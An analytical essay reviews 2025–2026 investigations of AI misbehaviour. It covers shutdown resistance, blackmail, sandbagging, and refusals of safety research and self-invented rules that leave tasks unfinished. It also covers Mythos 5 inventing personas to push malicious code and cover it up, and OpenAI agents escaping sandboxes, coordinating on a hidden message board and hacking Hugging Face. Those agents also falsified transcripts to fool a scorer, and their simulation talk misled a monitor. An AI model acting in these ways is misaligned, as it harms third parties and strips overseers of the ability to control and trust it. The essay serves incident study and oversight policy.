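In 2025, researchers found that models working on maths problems sometimes disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, even when told not to. This looked like self-preservation, which many arguments about loss of control predict. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the setting, they found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or comply with the shutdown, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts.

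Clarifying which instruction comes first should stop a confused model from resisting shutdown, but not a model that is protecting itself, because the shutdown threatens it just as much as before. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared.

This is good evidence for confusion, though a model with a weak preference for staying switched on might also obey a clear order. Another test would keep the conflicting instructions but replace the shutdown with something that only obstructs the task, such as a script that deletes the remaining problems. A confused model should disable the script about as often as it disabled the shutdown, while a self-protecting model should mostly leave the script alone. The original result is still a safety problem even if confusion explains all of it, because an off switch needs to work even when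 the instructions are badly written.

In the blackmail experiment that Hopman and colleagues studied, the prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 percent to 18 percent. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had almost no effect on whether it went on to blackmail anyone. The instruction therefore accounts for most of the blackmail, but the model still resorted to it in nearly one run in five without the instruction.

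The essay describes ten cases of alarming behaviour and gives a benign explanation for each. In one, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a maths test on purpose because it took a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to underperform. In another, when the permitted tool stopped working, Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule about which tool to use, but it followed the rule once the instructions covered that situation. In a third, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research. Anthropic investigated similar refusals in a later model and found that the model may have mistaken the requests for attempts to get around its safeguards.

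The essay's ten cases were chosen to make its point, so ten out of ten is not a success rate. Its broader claim is that researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour have largely found benign causes. That seems true of the experiments up to then, but "benign" covers quite different causes. A badly worded instruction can be fixed with one sentence. But another of the essay's benign explanations is that Claude Mythos Preview's eagerness to complete its user's task outweighed the risks of what it was doing, and a third is that Gemini sometimes treats its surroundings as a simulation without consequences. Neither of these involves a secret plan, yet both tendencies reappeared in 2026 when agents broke into real systems.

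### The critique of scheming experiments

In July 2025, researchers at UK AISI found that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, rested on weak theory and exaggerated their results, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* They compared this work to 1970s research on teaching chimpanzees sign language, in which researchers excited about talking to apes read too much into a few striking episodes.

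Anthropic's blackmail simulation was one experiment that drew such criticism. In it, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair of a fictional user who was going to deactivate it. Most news coverage did not mention that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. When a model found a more innocent way to save itself, such as emailing the chief executive, they removed that option and tried again.

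Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this approach, saying it was important to show people what the risks looked like and that a deliberately shocking demonstration was the best way to do so. Other researchers replied that such tests show what a model can do under particular conditions, even if they don't prove it will do the same in ordinary use.

This reply is fair, but it is a major concession, because an experiment designed only to produce blackmail can't show what motivated the model. The comparison by Hopman and colleagues is better evidence about motives because it has the control condition the critics asked for.

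Even a carefully controlled test can be artificial. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research defined covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, and measured it before and after training models against it. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that some of this improvement might come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

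People outside the laboratory make the same errors with less excuse. In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes one accusation by Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. He asked a Google model to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's code, and it reported intentional sabotage. Because a question like that can lead a model to answer yes, Kozloski could have asked it about code that Claude had never touched, to see how often the model still reported sabotage.

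Keeper's work logs are better evidence. Claude had agreed to keep all the members' stated preferences about looks unless they hurt accuracy, but its helper agents then removed those that mentioned skin tone. This was disobedient, but the same rule also removed preferences about freckles, which suggests clumsiness as much as ideology. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Anthropic's explanation for a related complaint, that Claude leaves tasks unfinished. The company says Claude sometimes invents rules for itself during long tasks and follows them too strictly. Anthropic had seen this in models with and without its latest training changes, which counts against the theory that those changes taught Claude to sabotage people.

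### The AI Security Institute's tests

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a mock computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop models from hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

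Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise's bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 percent). Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used messages that an earlier one had left in public, so the actions were not 19 separate failures.

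In that long effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, whereas the agent in the matplotlib case five months earlier had attacked its reviewer openly. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

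The institute gives four contributing factors:

- The agent pursued its goal persistently and tried routes that its operators hadn't intended.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task.
- Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.

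Only the first of these concerns the model. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the attack on the project, but it wouldn't have changed what Mythos 5 was willing to do. The faulty prompt can't be the whole cause, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

In August the institute couldn't say how far the agent, Mythos 5, had understood that its targets were real. It might innocently have taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by putting the model into simulated versions of the original evaluation.

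If the explanation were right, Mythos 5 should have attacked less often once it learned that the target was a real person. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The attack rate didn't fall. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

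Mythos 5's errors also suggest that it wasn't merely confused. A confused model should sometimes argue badly that its targets are real, but Mythos 5 argued badly only that they were simulated, which allowed it to carry on. The institute calls this "motivated reasoning".

Mythos 5 was right that its targets in the new tests were simulated, but its justifications were invalid and would have led it to the same conclusion about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation.

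The situation alone doesn't explain the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. However, the institute found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

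### Anthropic's four incidents

The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents in July and a fourth in August. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | What it said about the real target | What stopped it in reruns |
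|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It was simulated | An explicit statement that the system was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | It was simulated | Reasoning edited to say that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and took and deleted user data | It was real but part of the exercise | A note that access was prohibited |
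| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after its attempts to abandon the task had failed | It was part of the exercise | Anthropic didn't rerun this incident |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, arguably with good reason, that the systems they found were simulated. The company was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own when it realised its target was real.

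In September Anthropic withdrew the first judgment. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and concluded that all of them had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. The other was biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5, which was able to recognise signs of a real system but mostly didn't during the incident. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 percent of its actions.

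The company then added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. Mythos 5 wrote that the internet might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from 11 percent, but it carried on just as often as before, in about 45 percent. If a belief that it was in a simulation had been causing its behaviour, weakening that belief should have reduced the behaviour too.

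Clear evidence that a system was real had some effect on Mythos 5. When a line in the output stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it. So it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop. That is reckless even if its doubts were sincere, just as it is reckless for a driver to brake only when certain that the shape in the road is a child.

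Some of the behaviour looks more like the model continuing what it had started than like a considered judgment. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns in between. The model also contradicted itself under questioning. When it admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56 percent of cases to saying that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

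The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. The model usually acknowledged that the company was real, but in 75 percent of answers it said that it had permission. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of reruns in which the model went after the target fell only from 69 to 67 percent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23 percent, nearly all of it only reading data, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's mistake was about whether it had authorisation, not whether the company was real. It had hardly considered permission, and when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that nobody had.

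The internal research model's decision to back off was mostly luck. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. A single transcript can therefore make a model look safer than it is as easily as more dangerous. But the model always gave up when the instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, and did so within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

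Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. This rules out scheming as far as a transcript can. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 meets the stricter definition of misalignment, which requires knowing that it was violating its operators' intent. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when writing a note that it thought its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity also gave weak hints of unspoken doubts. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

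Whether Mythos 5 "really knew" may not matter much for early warning. A model that can persuade itself that any inconvenient fact is part of a simulation can do harm even if it is sincere. Its reasoning can also mislead others. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads agents' reasoning after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it took the talk of a simulation as evidence that the activity was allowed. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Human investigators who start from the chain of thought could make the same mistake.

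### Looking for the cause in training

Changing the prompt shows what triggers a behaviour, but not where the tendency came from. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source and found no single cause. One possible contributor is that models spend much of their training in simulated environments, so "this is a simulation" is usually a correct guess. Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, and the websites it was abusing in those episodes were fake.

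The company also now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of them partly on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version more usable, so the company released that one. Anthropic's alignment tests at the time had shown only a small difference between the two.

Anthropic later resumed training from a midpoint with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This applies the same one-change-at-a-time method to training. It provides better evidence about causes than reading any number of transcripts, but only the developer can easily do it.

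Newer models appear to behave better. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise like the real ones, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 percent for Claude Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a larger improvement on another test, in which most tasks could be solved only by leaving a deliberately weak test environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

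Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they notice tests. The usual worry is that a model that suspects a test will behave better than it would in real use, but the 2026 incidents suggest that it can also behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake, so their suspicion may have made them look worse than they are. To find out which effect is larger, testers would have to vary how realistic a scenario seems while keeping the task the same.

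For now, nearly everything the public knows about why these four incidents happened comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, so its account also needs checking by someone else. In September 2026 the company announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. It did publish two other reports on Anthropic that autumn, which are separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own risk report. The other covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its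 own development?* describes it as separate from the incident investigation.

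## Investigating a serious incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research wrote the other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Together they cover parts of the case almost hour by hour, including several points when OpenAI's staff had evidence of trouble and had to decide what to do.

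### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. As in other capture-the-flag tests, the agent must retrieve a hidden "flag", but here it must use that weakness. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and gave some agents enough budget to work for days. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access.

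The agents could still install software through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Many of them used the same login for it. Artifactory connected sandboxes that were otherwise separate, and it could also reach outside networks.

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into using the intended weakness, and no model in OpenAI's tests had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

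### What OpenAI saw in May

The trouble began in training, before anyone connected it with ExploitGym. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't download. The agent kept trying, and attacked Artifactory in the hope of reaching the internet. The attack failed, but the agent left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which was missing a protein database file, reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without hacking anything because the shared login already let them write files.

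On 26 May, agents reached the internet using a flaw in Artifactory and tips from the message board. OpenAI says that around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have.

So by late May somebody at OpenAI knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, and that some were getting out. OpenAI's account mentions no decision that followed. The team could have pressed OpenAI to remove the shared login, which it did six weeks later, or to search other training runs for similar notes.

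Pausing the training might have helped most. The research model that later led the attack trained during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet were open, so its training could have reinforced the use of both. OpenAI has since searched the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind that model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply. Agents also probed off-limits systems more and more often. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its interface didn't allow. It took full control of the machine to change the time, and received a reward.

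### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool detected scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

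The staff may have mistaken the network scan for a normal part of the test, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack. But no task called for a message board. The staff apparently didn't know that the agents had administrator rights, though they could have checked. The agents kept those rights for another week. Stopping the run would have wasted some computing time and delayed the results.

Whether the advice was careless depends partly on how many similar alerts the staff received, which neither report states. If hacking tests set off 200 harmless alerts a month, staff could not stop a run for each one. If this was the first alert to involve agents organising among themselves, it deserved much more attention. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

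### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. The next day, responders found an administrator account that agents had created and software they had installed to run their own commands. This time OpenAI quickly took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, built a clean replacement without the shared login and blocked the flaw. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

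This would have been a reasonable response to a human intruder, who has to start again from outside, but OpenAI was about to launch tens of thousands of agents in the same kind of environment, with the same habits and many of the same impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI's responders had identified the board on 27 June, but this information had evidently not reached the leaders.

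If those leaders had asked why the agents attacked Artifactory, they could have predicted that agents would look for another flaw. OpenAI could have restarted with a few hundred agents and watched them, and had another model read their reasoning as they worked. It could also have set aside the tasks that no model had ever solved, although a test of new abilities needs some of those. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since agents that found the new board wrote things like "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so those methods should do unusually well on it.

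Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's records began.

### The break-in

On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt Artifactory. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for ideas, and within six hours 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on this message board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential files when they processed it.

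Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. By that afternoon, one of them could run commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to parts of several computing clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

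The attack lost most of its force before Hugging Face shut it down. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, when OpenAI still had not noticed the attack.

### How OpenAI made the link

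Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI system, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Few organisations could have been running AI agents capable of such an attack, and OpenAI had cleaned up after a break-in by its own agents less than two weeks earlier. It could have searched its network records on 17 July for traffic to Hugging Face.

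The discovery instead began with an alert on 19 July about OpenAI's own systems. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights. Agents then took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They told Hugging Face and learned that it had already cancelled two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, eight weeks after its internal team first saw the message board.

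### The outside inquiry

OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

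The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts that its staff had selected and, late on the last day, a full copy of the main message board. To see how much was missing, the researchers picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found transcripts for only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and found transcripts for a quarter of them.

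OpenAI invited the team back twice, bringing the total to six days, and provided a much larger set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's address. The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This time METR could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. A result that good would be unlikely if the transcripts covered less than about 95 percent of the messages. The check is weaker evidence of coverage for agents that never used the board, which would be missing unless OpenAI's earlier searches had found them.

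The larger collection changed the researchers' findings as well as their confidence in them. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records, which a report written after the planned two days would have missed.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined the attack.

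The agents were surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. One recruit noted that the experiment was irreversible and that its "gut" was against running it, then apparently decided to go ahead because the result would be valuable to many others.

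Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One summed up its reasoning as "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, although it had itself found the stolen credentials and built the first malicious dataset.

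Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that they had nobody to tell or that reporting wasn't their task. It would be worth testing whether agents use a reporting channel when they have one. If agents mostly ignore it, the missing channel was not the main problem.

### What the agents wanted

The first accounts said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges repeating this claim and corrects it using METR's findings. OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, still gives roughly the original explanation, that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online.

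According to METR, by 9 July agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check.

The agents therefore put enormous effort into fooling a scorer that didn't exist. Some tried to replace their target programs with easier ones. Others tried to falsify records of their actions or interfere with the grading. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to look for information about how the scorer worked.

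The direct evidence for this motive is weaker than METR's summary suggests. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 were labeled as interested in both. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

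The timing is better evidence. The agents could already produce flags two days before the attack, so stolen flags would have helped them little. A genuine solution might still have been useful, since it would have passed the check they imagined, but many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. METR's explanation therefore seems more likely for most of them, though some were probably looking for answers.

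Both explanations describe reward hacking, but they call for different remedies. If agents are only trying to get the answers, a company can store the answers where the agents can't reach them. On METR's account, that would not have prevented the attack. The agents' belief that someone was checking for cheating did not make them honest, and it gave them a reason to falsify records. To measure how much this belief mattered, an investigator could tell some agents that the scorer reads transcripts and others that it doesn't, then compare how often each group tries to tamper with the transcripts.

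Neither explanation fully accounts for the agents' willingness to help one another even to their own detriment. OpenAI suspects that training in which agents worked together through an official collaboration tool taught them that cooperation is useful, and that they then cooperated where nobody had asked them to. An OpenAI researcher suggested a similar explanation to METR, but the terms of the inquiry did not allow METR to investigate it.

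### What limited the inquiry

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so METR couldn't examine the message boards of May and early June or the capture of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts it saw date from 7 July or later. Only one was from before the clean-up of 6 July, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical had happened between that transcript and the clean-up.

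The agreement also ruled out three questions that METR had wanted such inquiries to answer: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These may be the most important questions for anyone using the case as an early warning.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version had more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the research model. METR kept the right to say whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions, and it says they did not, except where the report notes otherwise. This is a useful safeguard, though readers still have to trust METR's judgement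 of what was important.

The agents had falsified some of the evidence by faking results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, so that the record no longer matched what they had done. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, and it can't rule out having missed more skilful ones, which would be harder to spot. It argues, reasonably, that agents would probably have made some middling attempts before a perfect one, and it saw none. It also found no sign that agents had tried to falsify their chains of thought, where they often described the tampering openly.

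OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about how far the tampering got. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the attempts METR found. OpenAI should explain which explanation is correct, because its plans for preventing another incident rely heavily on monitoring.

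METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If the average were only two million, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 65 working years to finish them. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and, separately, invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

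Sol's accounts also tended to favour the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another AI agent review the case, and that agent's review suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

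Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that Sol was lying in some of its analysis. METR saw no specific sign of this but wasn't confident it would have noticed. A model from another company could have read a sample of the same transcripts as a check. The researchers could also have planted some transcripts with known misbehaviour to see how much of it Sol reported. Neither check would be perfect, since different models can miss the same things, but a large disagreement would have shown where people needed to read the transcripts themselves.

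### What a full investigation needs

METR had set out a standard for such inquiries a month before it reported. As The Decoder describes the standard, investigators should first establish what happened, including which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They should also examine whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

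The second part is a root-cause investigation into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. METR expects all this to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was a narrower one.

| What a full investigation needs | What the August inquiry had |
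|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, and one from June |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None |
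| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The most serious gap was probably METR's lack of access to the main model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted this research model, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just helped break into another company, but it meant METR couldn't rerun most of these agents with changes to check its conclusions about them, as Anthropic had done for its own incidents.

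No outsider has checked OpenAI's explanation of the cause. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It reports that in preliminary experiments, agents tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. If that result is right, it is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but less so about research, where companies often run models without those protections. Even a hundredfold cut in July might have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent was enough to find the credentials.

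### Who should investigate

Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who point out that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. OpenAI chose the dates, held the records, approved the questions and could redact the results, so the examinations were not independent by the standards of an air-crash inquiry.

METR partly concedes the point in a footnote. It says it did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in after future incidents, and that this concern affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions.

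The admission is unusually frank, but readers can't tell which judgements it applies to. Still, METR's report is unflattering to OpenAI. It contradicts OpenAI's account of the motive and describes hundreds of agents knowingly exceeding their instructions without any of them telling a human. When the researchers said their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back, and the extra transcripts made the company look worse. The findings therefore deserve a good deal of trust. The lack of independence did the most damage by limiting what METR could examine, and a more outspoken report under the same terms would have had the same gaps.

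Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States. It would have its own staff and resources, could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. CSET has also proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting. On 31 July, before either report on the incident existed, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called for an immediate congressional investigation. Some members of Congress have focused on prevention instead, with bills that would create an emergency power to halt AI models and accredited security audits, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

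Covino and colleagues note that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models, and that the state laws would probably yield only a summary even if they applied. They suggest questions for Congress to ask every leading AI company, including how often its internal agents exceeded their authorised limits in the past year and how many of those cases it disclosed. An investigator with legal powers could ask for the same figures and choose the period it examined, which in this case would have included the events of May and 19 July.

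METR's worry about discouraging companies applies much less to an investigator that doesn't need an invitation. It still applies in another way, because an investigator can only act on incidents it hears about. Hugging Face was going to report this one whatever OpenAI did, but when an agent escapes inside a company and harms nobody outside, the first evidence may be a worried employee's message. If such messages can bring in federal investigators, some managers will prefer that employees not write them.

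Aviation handles this by leaving near misses to a confidential reporting scheme that NASA runs separately from the NTSB. American law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that its investigators can concentrate on causes. A similar division could work for AI. A federal body would investigate when an AI system broke into someone else's systems or did other serious harm, and groups like METR would continue to examine lesser cases with the companies' agreement. Companies might cooperate more willingly with METR if the alternative was a subpoena.

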